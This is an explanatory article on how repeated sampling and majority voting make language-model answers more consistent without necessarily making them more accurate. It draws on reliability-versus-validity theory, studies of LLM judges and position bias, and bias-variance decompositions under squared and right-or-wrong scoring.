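# Consistency and accuracy when language-model answers are combined: why less variance need not mean more correct answers

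## How answers from a language model are sampled and combined

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. It answers a question one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and usually picks each token partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. A common way to reduce this variation is to ask the question many times and return the most frequent answer. This makes the output more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because the model's most frequent answer to some questions is wrong.

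### From next-token probabilities to a distribution over answers

At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the vocabulary size at roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities, giving a token with score z a probability proportional to exp(z). A random draw then selects one token. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line of length one, cut into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities, so that a token with probability 0.45 covers 45% of the line. The program appends the selected token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text.

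The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Many different texts can end in the same answer. For example, one solution to an arithmetic problem may subtract first and then multiply, another may multiply first and then subtract, and both may end in 18. The model's probability of answering 18 is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end in 18. Computing this sum for every possible answer would give the model's answer distribution for that question.

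Nobody can compute the sum directly, because there are about 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens by Aboulalaâ's count. But each run of the model draws from the answer distribution, so we can estimate the distribution by running the model repeatedly and counting how often each answer appears. Each draw is called a *sample*. The probability that a single sample is correct is the question's *success rate*, q, and the answer with the highest probability is the *modal answer*. Both depend on the model, the question, the prompt and the sampling settings.

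### Temperature

The best-known of those settings is temperature, a positive number T that divides every score before the softmax. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they sum to one. Suppose there are only two tokens, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. These stay the same at T = 1, become 0.69 and 0.31 at T = 0.5, and become 0.55 and 0.45 at T = 2. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token more probable, and raising it makes the probabilities more equal. As T approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches one, so "temperature zero" means always taking the most likely next token, which researchers also call greedy decoding.

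Temperature is applied token by token, but it also changes the distribution of answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied it in steps of 0.1 on mathematics problems in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*. As the temperature rose, single samples became less accurate while large votes became more accurate, often doing best near T = 1. With few samples per question, a lower temperature worked better. If the result of a very large vote changes with the temperature, then the modal answer must have changed on some questions, so it depends on the temperature as well as the model.

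Many users can no longer choose the temperature. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set it to 1 by default, and Aboulalaâ notes that several leading models now reject any other value. A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT-5 models*, quotes an error message to that effect, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* tells developers that the model ignores the setting. To get steadier answers from such a model, a user has to combine samples.

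### Why repeated runs differ

Most of the variation between runs comes from the random sampling of tokens. If two runs draw different tokens early on, the model continues from different texts, and a small difference in wording can grow into a different line of reasoning and a different result.

At temperature zero the model always picks the token with the highest score, but Anthropic warns in its documentation that results are still not fully deterministic. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the cause to rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. That size depends on how busy the server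 is, which the user cannot see or control. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

The company's researchers asked a Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 responses were identical, but the model ran somewhat slower. Both birthplaces are correct, so texts can differ in wording without giving different answers, and any method that combines answers has to ignore such differences.

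### Majority voting

The standard method for doing so comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Papers often refer to it as "self-consistency". The more descriptive name is *majority vote*, although the winning answer needs only more votes than any other and may fall short of half. It builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt leads the model to write out its reasoning before its answer. The procedure goes like this:

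1. Put the question to the model with a prompt that elicits written reasoning. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues placed eight worked examples in front of each question.
2. Draw several samples independently, at a temperature above zero. Their main experiments used 40 per question, at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7.
3. Extract the final answer from each text and discard the reasoning. The worked examples all closed with the words "The answer is", so a simple program could pick out what followed.
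4. Count the answers and return the most frequent one.

In one illustration, a sample works out that a woman has 9 eggs left to sell at $2 each and concludes that she makes $18. The vote counts only the final answer, 18. Another sample that reaches 18 by different steps adds a vote for the same answer, while one that makes a mistake along the way arrives at a different number.

The case for voting rests on the hypothesis by Wang and colleagues that correct chains of reasoning, however varied, tend to agree on their final answer more than incorrect chains do. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) gives the same intuition, that there are many ways to get a question wrong and usually very few to get it right. If correct chains agree and incorrect ones produce many different answers, the correct answer can win with well under half of the votes. Early results were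 consistent with this. On a set of school mathematics problems, voting improved the score of Google's PaLM model by 17.9 percentage points over temperature zero.

Errors tend to scatter across different answers, but this holds better for some questions than for others. Mistaken chains can give any number of different answers to a sum, but they all give the same answer to a yes-or-no question because it has only one wrong answer. Even on open questions, many chains can make the same tempting mistake.

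Wang and colleagues tried weighting each vote by the probability of its text, adjusted for length, but accuracy hardly changed because the model had given nearly the same probability to all of its texts, correct or not. The useful information is therefore in the vote count, which estimates the model's answer distribution. Li and colleagues also describe the vote as an estimate of a "true" distribution, by which they mean the model's own, and that may well peak at a wrong answer. The estimate settles fairly quickly. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems*, 64 samples were enough to reach 97% of the accuracy of a much larger vote on competition mathematics, and 16 were enough on school problems.

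Counting answers also requires recognizing when two of them are the same. This is easy with numbers and multiple-choice letters but hard with free text, where two samples rarely match word for word. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups answers whose lists are similar enough, and chooses the group with the highest total confidence. The result therefore depends partly on the similarity threshold used for grouping.

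### Other ways of reducing variation

Majority voting is one of several ways to combine answers. When the answer is a quantity, such as a forecast or a price, one can instead average the samples, which makes use of near misses that a vote would treat as disagreement. One can also pool answers from several different models, unlike Wang and colleagues, who call their method a "self-ensemble" because all of its votes come from one model. To grade a piece of work, a panel of models can each give a verdict, and the panel then returns the average or the most common one.

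Temperature zero is the cheapest option, since it needs only one run. People sometimes treat it as a shortcut to the answer that a large vote would return, on the reasoning that both pick out what the model finds most likely. They can come apart, and a small example shows how. Suppose a model can open its solution to a problem in three ways:

| Opening | Probability of the opening | Then answers 15 | Then answers 12 |
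|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

At temperature zero, the model picks the most likely opening, A, and then answers 15. But the total probability of 15 is 0.36 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.42, while that of 12 is 0.04 + 0.27 + 0.27 = 0.58. The modal answer is therefore 12, and a vote over many samples would return it.

Choosing the most likely token at every step does not in general produce the most likely text, as Aboulalaâ points out. But even a perfect search for the most likely text would not help here, because it would return opening A followed by 15, which has probability 0.36, more than any other single text in the table. The answer 12 has the highest total probability because two routes lead to it, and only a method that adds the probabilities of those routes can identify it as the most likely answer.

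Neither answer in the example has to be correct, so the gap does not by itself favour voting. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Test-Time Computing* (2025) analyses a setting where voting does better, in which a simplified model must recover a set of hidden coefficients from a small number of examples. With ten coefficients, the paper's bounds give temperature zero at most about a 20% chance of finding them all and majority voting at least 99.8%, because the greedy rule tends to get stuck in a loop. By contrast, *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) finds that greedy decoding does well on questions about images, where the answer is often a single letter, number or colour, and proves it optimal under a stated condition. When the first token is the whole answer, there are no routes to add up, so the likeliest token, which greedy decoding picks, is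 the modal answer.

### Two questions, and the difference between a question and a benchmark

Suppose a test has two questions, each with two possible answers. The model's success rate is 0.9 on the first and 0.3 on the second, so a single sample per question has an average accuracy of 60%. What happens to this accuracy if a majority vote replaces the single sample?

| Samples in the vote | Right on question 1 | Right on question 2 | Average accuracy | Chance that two repeated votes agree |
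|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 59.4% | 80.3% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 16.3% | 57.7% | 85.5% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 7.8% | 53.9% | 92.8% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Each added sample makes the output of a vote more consistent, and in the limit the consistency is perfect. Accuracy can fall as this happens. If a model has a 90% chance of answering one question correctly and a 30% chance on another, the vote moves the first chance to 100%, a gain of 10 points, and the second to 0%, a loss of 30. This happens even when the procedure works correctly, because a large enough vote returns the more likely answer whether or not it is correct, as a short proof in *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) confirms.

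Accuracy can also rise at first and then decline as more answers are combined. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) shows that this happens on some mixtures of easy and hard questions. For example, on an equal mix of questions with success rates of 0.75 and 0.4, average accuracy rises from 57.5% for one sample to a peak of 61.0% for a vote of seven, then declines towards 50%. A developer who tested only small votes would wrongly expect larger ones to keep improving accuracy.

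The example works because "accuracy" can be measured on one question or on a benchmark, a set of test questions with known answers. On one question, it is the chance that the procedure returns the correct answer. On a benchmark, it is the average of those chances over all the questions. For a single sample, the chance is the success rate q, and the average of q over the benchmark is the model's *single-sample accuracy*. Published results are mostly benchmark averages, which can barely change even when the chances on individual questions change a lot. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% on 198 hard science problems, but made a correct answer less likely on 56.6% of them. The average still rose because a few problems gained as much as 66 percentage points.

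Single-sample accuracy also does not determine how accurate a vote will be. The two-question test has an average of 60%, and a large vote lowers it to 50%. On a test of two-answer questions that each have a success rate of 0.6, the average is again 60%, but a large vote gets every question right. Voting can therefore change which of two models scores higher. A model that is always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest scores 70% with or without voting. It beats a model with a success rate of 0.6 on every question when each gives one sample, but scores far below it when both vote. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) reports such a reversal in practice, in which the model with the lower accuracy on single calls overtook the other after voting.

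## Reliability and validity

Psychologists distinguished consistency from accuracy long before language models existed. In measurement theory, *reliability* is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and *validity* is the degree to which it measures what its users want to measure. Someone who takes two versions of a test rarely gets exactly the same score on both, and a test with very steady scores may still measure the wrong thing. The theory fits best where a model gives scores, such as when one model (a "judge") grades another's work. It includes an exact formula for how much averaging repeated runs can help.

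### Stable scores and random error

Suppose a judge grades one essay four times on a scale of 1 to 10 and gives it 6, 8, 7 and 7. In classical test theory, each observed score is X = T + E. Here T is the average score the judge would give the essay over endlessly many runs, perhaps 7, and E is the difference between a particular run's score and T. Textbooks call T the "true score", but "stable score" is a less misleading name, because T is only this judge's average and would still be 7 if the essay deserved a 4.

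Over a collection of essays, reliability is the stable share of the variance in the observed scores:

ρ = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

If the stable scores T have a variance of 4 and the random error also has a variance of 4, the reliability ρ is 0.5. T cannot be observed directly, but one can estimate ρ by grading every essay twice and correlating the two sets of scores. The errors of the two runs are unrelated, so the sets have only T in common, and their correlation equals ρ.

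Validity is harder to define. Researchers often express it as a correlation with true quality, or with a substitute such as expert ratings, but many psychologists use the word more broadly. A measurement module from the University of Iowa (IMRF, 2022) describes the term as widely misused and raises the question of whether validity belongs to a test or to its scores and their use. Messick (1994), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats validation as scientific inquiry into what scores mean. On this view, the same scores can be valid for one purpose but not another.

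In an example from *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten required points. Its totals correlated at 0.92 with the correct totals, so they would rank the answers well. But the model accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so too many answers would reach a pass mark. Correlation does not measure general leniency, because adding a point to every score leaves it unchanged.

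In everyday English, "reliable" means trustworthy, which includes being right, and papers on language models often use it that way. For example, *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's "reliable capability" as the share of questions it answers correctly in every wording tested. A model that gave the same wrong answer to every wording would score zero on this measure, but a psychometrician would call it perfectly reliable.

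### How much averaging helps

Charles Spearman laid out the notions of correlation, reliability and correction for unreliability in a 1904 paper, according to an encyclopedia entry from the PMC Lab. Averaging k runs leaves the stable score unchanged and divides the variance of the error by k. Putting this into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

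ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A second formula, for *attenuation*, connects reliability to validity. Let r be the correlation between the stable score and true quality. Random error spreads the scores out without making them follow quality any more closely, so the correlation that we observe is smaller:

observed correlation = r × √ρ

If the measure of quality is noisy too, as expert ratings are, the observed correlation shrinks further because it is also multiplied by the square root of that measure's reliability.

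Take a judge whose stable score correlates 0.3 with true quality and whose single runs have a reliability of 0.5.

| Runs averaged | Reliability | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 0.30 (0.295 before rounding) |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.30 |

Averaging eight runs makes the judge's scores far more repeatable but raises their correlation with quality only from 0.21 to 0.28, and more runs cannot raise it above 0.3. A second judge has a reliability of only 0.3, but its stable score correlates 0.8 with quality. A single run of this judge correlates 0.44 with quality, and an average of eight runs correlates 0.70. Someone choosing between the two by reliability alone would pick the first judge, even though its scores are less closely related to quality.

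Grading more essays does not help either. G. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives the same shrinkage and warns that more observations do not remove it. Grading more essays once each only makes our estimate of the first judge's correlation, 0.21, more precise. To raise that correlation, we need more runs per essay.

These formulas apply to averages, not majority votes. Averaging more runs doesn't change an essay's stable score, so if r is positive, it can only raise the observed correlation. But a majority vote changes the long-run result, which is why larger votes could lower accuracy in the earlier two-question example.

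### Runs, wordings and judges

A reliability figure depends on what changes between measurements. Repeating an identical prompt measures *test-retest reliability*. Asking for the same thing in different words measures reliability across wordings, and giving the same work to several judges measures reliability between judges. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose a judge gives higher marks when its instructions use "assess" instead of "evaluate". Its marks may still be perfectly repeatable with either word. Averaging many runs of one prompt does not reduce the effect of the word choice, but averaging over several wordings does.

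In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) found such a split when they made small edits to the prompts of seven judges, adding typos or line breaks or swapping in synonyms. Their main coefficient estimates the share of variation in the scores that comes from differences between the items rather than from measurement error. When the judges graded images, this coefficient was high, at 0.80 to 0.96, but the same judges failed a separate test of stability under the edits, and their scores barely correlated with human ratings. On text, the correlations with human ratings were moderate, at 0.2 to 0.5.

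Two larger studies tested whether models give the same answer to paraphrases of a question. Both always took the model's most likely output, so nearly every change of answer came from the wording. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and in five paraphrases. On average, a model's answer varied with the wording on 15–30% of the questions in a benchmark. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases, but their ranking hardly changed, so a ranking of models can be reliable across wordings even when many of their individual answers are not.

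Lunardi and colleagues also compared consistency with accuracy. Among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones were more accurate (a correlation of 0.79). Among smaller models the relation was reversed (−0.51). The scores of the weakest models suggest why. Five of them, from four different developers, had nearly the same accuracy as one another on each of the six benchmarks, close to the 25% expected from guessing. This would happen if they all chose the same option number for every question, which would also make them perfectly consistent under paraphrase. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the positive correlation among the larger ones is probably the better guide to current systems.

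Faghih and colleagues used open-ended questions and checked their paraphrases more strictly. Human annotators agreed that 92–98% of a sample had exactly the same meaning as the original. Across 13 models and four benchmarks, average accuracy usually moved by no more than five points, but many individual results changed and cancelled out in the average. In the worst case, the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings for more than 23% of questions. Up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases produced conflicting results.

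Some of this variation behaves like random error, and combining answers to different wordings removes it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original wordings, 89.7% on average over all wordings, and 93.6% when Faghih and colleagues took a majority vote over the wordings. The vote recovered most of the loss but did not raise the score above that for the original wordings. On a harder set, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B scored 80.7% on the original wordings, 73.5% on average, and 76.3% with the vote. Such a vote does not correct answers that are wrong in most wordings.

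### Whether validity requires reliability

Textbooks commonly teach that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity. The judge whose correlation stops at 0.3 shows why it is not sufficient. The argument that it is necessary comes from the attenuation formula, in which r cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed √ρ. A score with a reliability of 0.5 can correlate at most 0.71 with quality, and a score with zero reliability cannot correlate with it at all.

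The education researcher Pamela Moss challenged this in her 1994 article *Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?* She considered assessments such as portfolios of students' work, where readers who know the context discuss the work and judge it together. Classical test theory treats disagreement between readers as error, but Moss argued that readers can learn something about the work from their disagreement and reach a better decision by discussing it. Standardizing the tasks and scoring would raise agreement, but might also exclude some of what the assessment was meant to measure.

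Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, replied that there can be validity without reliability if reliability means only particular statistics, such as correlations between raters, but not if it means the credibility of the evidence for the conclusion one wants to draw. Matters, Pitman and O'Brien (1998), in *Validity and reliability in educational assessment and testing*, partly agreed with Moss. They held that standardized measurement and judgement in context both have a role, and that judgement in context deserved a larger role than it had been given.

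The objection applies even when the reliability between judges is zero. Suppose a paper's quality is the sum of its statistics and its writing, which are unrelated and equally important. One reviewer scores only the statistics and another only the writing, both without error. Their scores have a correlation of zero, so the reliability between judges is also zero. Yet each reviewer's score correlates 0.71 with overall quality, and the average of the two scores correlates perfectly with it. This does not break the √ρ limit, because each reviewer would give exactly the same score again.

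Moss is therefore right that a valid assessment does not need its judges to agree with one another. The limit concerns only whether the final score would come out the same if the whole procedure were repeated. Averaging can also make the final score repeatable for a judge whose single runs are noisy. But a final score that is mostly noise cannot track quality, however well the assessors understand the context.

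### What a reliability figure describes

Reliability is the variance of the stable scores divided by the total variance, so it depends on how much the essays differ as well as on the judge's random error. If that error has a variance of 1, reliability is 0.8 on essays whose stable scores have a variance of 4. With the same random error, it falls to 0.2 on nearly equal essays, whose stable scores have a variance of 0.25.

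Zhu criticizes applying classical test theory to model judges. One of the statistics he examines is the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, KR-20, which estimates reliability from a single round of yes-or-no verdicts. It is high when answers that satisfy one point on a checklist also tend to satisfy the others. Zhu wrote 210 answers himself, by a procedure that fixed which points each one contained, so he knew the correct verdicts. On the 180 for which Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable output, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A scorer that made no mistakes would therefore get almost the same coefficient as the judge, so 0.52 does not show how accurate the judge was.

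The near-equality was partly luck. The judge was wrong on 4.72% of its verdicts, and randomly scattered errors at that rate would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. But the errors were clustered, and repeating an error within one answer makes the verdicts look more consistent, which raised KR-20 again. When Zhu held the error rate at 4.72% in simulations and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

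Zhu tested one judge on a small set of answers, but his main point follows from the definition of reliability and does not depend on which model he chose. Low reliability may only mean that the items were of similar quality, which weakens Choi and colleagues' rule that a reliability below 0.7 suggests a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu concludes that any claim about the judge itself requires either correct labels or a test that varies the wording of the instructions.

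### Repeatable judges with a position bias

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models from nine providers as judges that read two responses and pick the better one. The pairs came from three benchmarks: MT-Bench, with 2,391 pairs and expert human verdicts; JudgeBench, with 350 items that have objectively correct answers; and RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs in which one response is known to be preferable. They collected about 541,000 judgments, all at temperature zero.

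For 16 of the judges, Norman and colleagues measured both test-retest reliability and *position bias*, a tendency to favour whichever response comes first or second. They presented each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time, and they measured bias as the distance from one half. Two judges had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 but a position bias above 0.10. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 and a bias of 0.192, so it chose one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125.

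Norman and colleagues call this a "consistency-bias paradox", but the name suggests a more general pattern than they found. Several leading judges had very little position bias, with values of 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.004 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a test-retest reliability of 0.977, a bias of only 0.038, and some of the best agreement with the correct labels on JudgeBench. The results for the two biased judges show that high repeatability can coexist with a large bias, but they are not evidence that making a judge more repeatable makes it more biased.

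High test-retest figures are also easy to get at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Detecting a preference for the first response requires swapping the order of the responses, because repeating the comparison in the same order cannot reveal it. Combining the verdicts from both orders largely cancels the preference.

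The study also found that agreement with human verdicts looks much weaker after a correction for chance. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of the human verdicts on MT-Bench, but its kappa was only 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third. That cannot be the whole explanation, because kappa would then be 0.77. The percentage excludes pairs that humans called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

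All of these measurements were taken over five weeks in March and April 2026, using English text and a single prompt template. Norman and colleagues turned off reasoning in models that normally write it out before a verdict, so these models may be more or less biased in ordinary use.

### Stable errors in gene selection and medicine

Consistency and accuracy also diverge when models analyse data. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on gene activity in lung cancer samples and asked them to select genes from it. Each model did every task ten times at temperature zero. Riasat compared their lists with a reference from DESeq2, a standard statistical program, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

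In one task the models had to choose the 20 most promising of 127 borderline genes. Each model returned the same list in all ten runs, a stability of 1.00. The index of overlap with the reference list was 1.00 for Gemini, 0.14 for GPT (5 of its 20 genes were on the list) and zero for Claude.

In this task, a model could have followed its instructions well and still differed from the reference, because the models were asked to weigh both the size of each gene's effect and the statistical evidence for it, while the reference ranked genes by the statistical evidence alone. A simpler task, which gives clearer evidence, was to list every gene whose adjusted p-value lay between 0.05 and 0.10. This requires only reading a column of the table and has one correct answer, a list of 35 genes. The models' outputs were again nearly always the same from run to run, but their overlaps with the correct list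 were only 0.47 for GPT, 0.28 for Gemini and zero for Claude. In another task, Claude repeatedly returned 20 gene names that were not in the table.

Riasat also compared two prompts that she describes as equivalent in meaning, although one of them told the models to rank mainly by effect size. Gemini's lists changed almost completely (an overlap of 0.08), while Claude's stayed the same. Changing the list was a reasonable response to a different instruction, and Claude's perfect consistency may have been a failure to follow it. The study covers only one table and three models, so it can't be used to estimate how common such errors are. It does show that ten identical outputs are weak evidence that the output is correct, even for a task as simple as filtering a column.

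A stronger claim is that more consistent models are worse. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports evidence for this in medicine. It tests a model by asking it to produce something that meets a criterion, then asking the same model whether its output does so. For example, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question. Its score is the rate at which the second step agrees with the first, corrected for chance. The paper calls this "self-consistency", but it is different from majority voting and from agreement between repeated runs.

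Mancoridis and Hitzig measured the consistency of ten models and compared it with how often each model reproduced mistakes from a physician-confirmed catalogue. Across 440 combinations of a model and a medical concept, greater consistency was associated with more mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy on a medical exam benchmark. They estimated that a 0.1 rise in the consistency score was associated with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake (p = 0.036).

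Although there are 440 data points, the evidence rests largely on a comparison of ten models, which differ in many other ways. This is because the association between consistency and mistakes holds between models but not within them. Knowing on which concepts a given model is most consistent does not help predict where it makes mistakes (p = 0.66). Much of the effect also comes from one of the 12 consistency tests, in which a model produces a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then evaluates it. Some models may tend to approve whatever they see, which would raise their consistency score on many of the tests and could also lead them to overlook a missing safety warning. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency. Their result is a good reason not to choose a medical model for its consistency, but it does not show that making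 a particular model more consistent would cause it to make more mistakes.

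## Bias and variance under squared error and under right-or-wrong scoring

A judge that adds a point to every score keeps the same correlation with quality, but its scores are a point too high. To count that kind of mistake, statisticians split error into *bias*, which stays the same across repetitions, and *variance*, the variation between them. Averaging and voting both reduce variance. Whether this also reduces the total error depends on how we score the result.

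### Squared error

Let t be the true value of some quantity. Suppose a model's estimates of it have a long-run mean m and a variance v, so that the bias is m − t. Take n independent estimates and call their average A. Its error has two parts:

A − t = (A − m) + (m − t)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (A − m)² + 2(A − m)(m − t) + (m − t)². The middle term has an expected value of zero, because A is equal to m on average and m − t is a constant. The expected value of the first term is the variance of A, which is v/n for independent estimates. Therefore:

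expected squared error = (m − t)² + v/n = bias² + variance/n

With a bias of 12 and a standard deviation of 10, the expected squared error is 144 + 100 = 244 for one estimate and 144 + 4 = 148 for the average of 25 estimates. Averaging more estimates cannot bring the error below 144, the squared bias.

The v/n term requires independence, but a weaker guarantee holds for any set of estimates x₁, …, xₙ, however they arose:

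average of (xᵢ − t)² = (A − t)² + average of (xᵢ − A)²

The last term cannot be negative, so the squared error of the average is never larger than the average squared error of its members. This is a consequence of convexity. The graph of a square curves upwards, so the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. For example, if the truth is 100 and two estimates are 104 and 120, their squared errors are 16 and 400, which average 208. The squared error of their mean, 112, is 144. That is better than picking one of the two at random would do on average, but worse than the estimate of 104, so averaging need not beat the best member.

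Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the formula on OpenAI's language model o4-mini. They asked it for the probability of each option on a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, 320 times per question, and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to one over the group size, and the bias did not change. They also found that variance made up a larger share of a model's error when it reasoned for longer, which suggests that averaging can remove a larger share of the error on long problems. But the bias can still be large on a hard problem.

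The formula assumes that m stays fixed, but other ways of reducing variance can change it. For example, in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the founding year of an organization called Kreeda Bharti. The correct answer is 1992. At temperature zero the model always answered 1986, while at the default temperature its answers were 1991.7 ± 8.4. If 8.4 is a standard deviation, the expected squared error is 36 at temperature zero, about 71 for one sample at the default temperature, and about 7 for the average of ten such samples.

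On a second question, about the draining of Lake Fucino, the model answered 1870 at temperature zero and 1875 ± 5 at temperature 1. The correct year is 1878, so an average of many samples would be closer than the temperature-zero answer. Both would be wrong on a quiz that accepts only the exact year, but a single sample might happen to be right.

### Right-or-wrong scoring

*A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Domingos, 2000) defines bias and variance in a way that works for both kinds of scoring. Both definitions use a "main prediction", the value that differs least, on average, from all the predictions. This is the mean under squared error and the most frequent prediction (a language model's modal answer) under right-or-wrong scoring. Bias is the penalty for the main prediction, and variance is the average penalty the predictions would receive if the main prediction were the truth.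 Domingos was considering classifiers trained on different data sets, but the same algebra applies to repeated samples from one model.

Under right-or-wrong scoring, the bias B on a question is 0 if the modal answer is correct and 1 if it is wrong. The variance V is the probability that a sampled answer differs from the modal answer.

- If the modal answer is correct, a sample is wrong exactly when it differs from it, so the error rate is V.
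- If the modal answer is wrong, a sample that differs from it must be correct, so the error rate is 1 − V.

One formula covers both cases:

error rate = B + (1 − 2B)V

Variance adds error in the first case and removes it in the second. When the modal answer is wrong, V is just the success rate q, since only the stray samples are correct. A very large vote eliminates them and raises the error rate from 1 − q to 1. (With more than two possible answers, a stray sample may be wrong too, so variance removes less error.)

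Averaging the formula over a set of questions gives the average bias plus what Domingos calls the *net variance*, which is the summed variance on questions with a correct modal answer minus the summed variance on the others, divided by the total number of questions. In the earlier two-question test, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.3, the average bias is 0.5 and the net variance is (0.1 − 0.3)/2 = −0.1, which add up to the single-sample error rate of 0.4. A very large vote removes the net variance, which raises the error rate to 0.5. On any set of two-answer questions, the net variance equals the change in accuracy from a very large vote, so the vote lowers accuracy when the net variance is negative.

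Other researchers define variance differently. Zor and Windeatt (2021) report in *A unifying approach on bias and variance analysis for classification* that there is still no universally accepted way to split error into bias and variance under right-or-wrong scoring. Some definitions allow negative variance, and others attribute bias even to the best possible classifier. These disagreements are about terminology and do not change how often a vote is correct.

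### One set of estimates under both rules

Squared error and right-or-wrong scoring can lead to opposite conclusions about the same numbers. Suppose the truth is 100 and a model's estimates follow a normal distribution with mean 112 and standard deviation 10. One user cares about the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the expected squared error. Another needs an estimate within 8 of the truth and can't use any other.

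| Estimates averaged | Root-mean-square error | Chance of landing within 8 of the truth | Typical 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6 | 32% | 92 to 132 | 78% |
| 4 | 13.0 | 21% | 102 to 122 | 33% |
| 25 | 12.2 | 2% | 108 to 116 | under 0.01% |
| 100 | 12.0 | under 0.01% | 110 to 114 | under 0.01% |

Averaging 25 estimates modestly improves results for the first user but makes them much worse for the second, who accepts only values from 92 to 108. Single estimates vary enough to fall in that range about a third of the time, whereas the averages cluster around 112.

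A wider tolerance reverses the second result. If any answer within 15 of the truth counts as correct, then 112 is correct, and averaging 25 estimates raises the chance of success from 61% to 93%. This matches Domingos's finding that less variance helps when the value the estimates converge on counts as correct, and hurts otherwise.

The last two columns show a further danger in using the usual 95% interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 × 10/√n, which allows for variance but not bias. As n grows, the interval narrows around 112 and soon excludes the true value, so a reader who takes a narrow interval as a sign of accuracy would be most confident when the interval is almost certain to be wrong.

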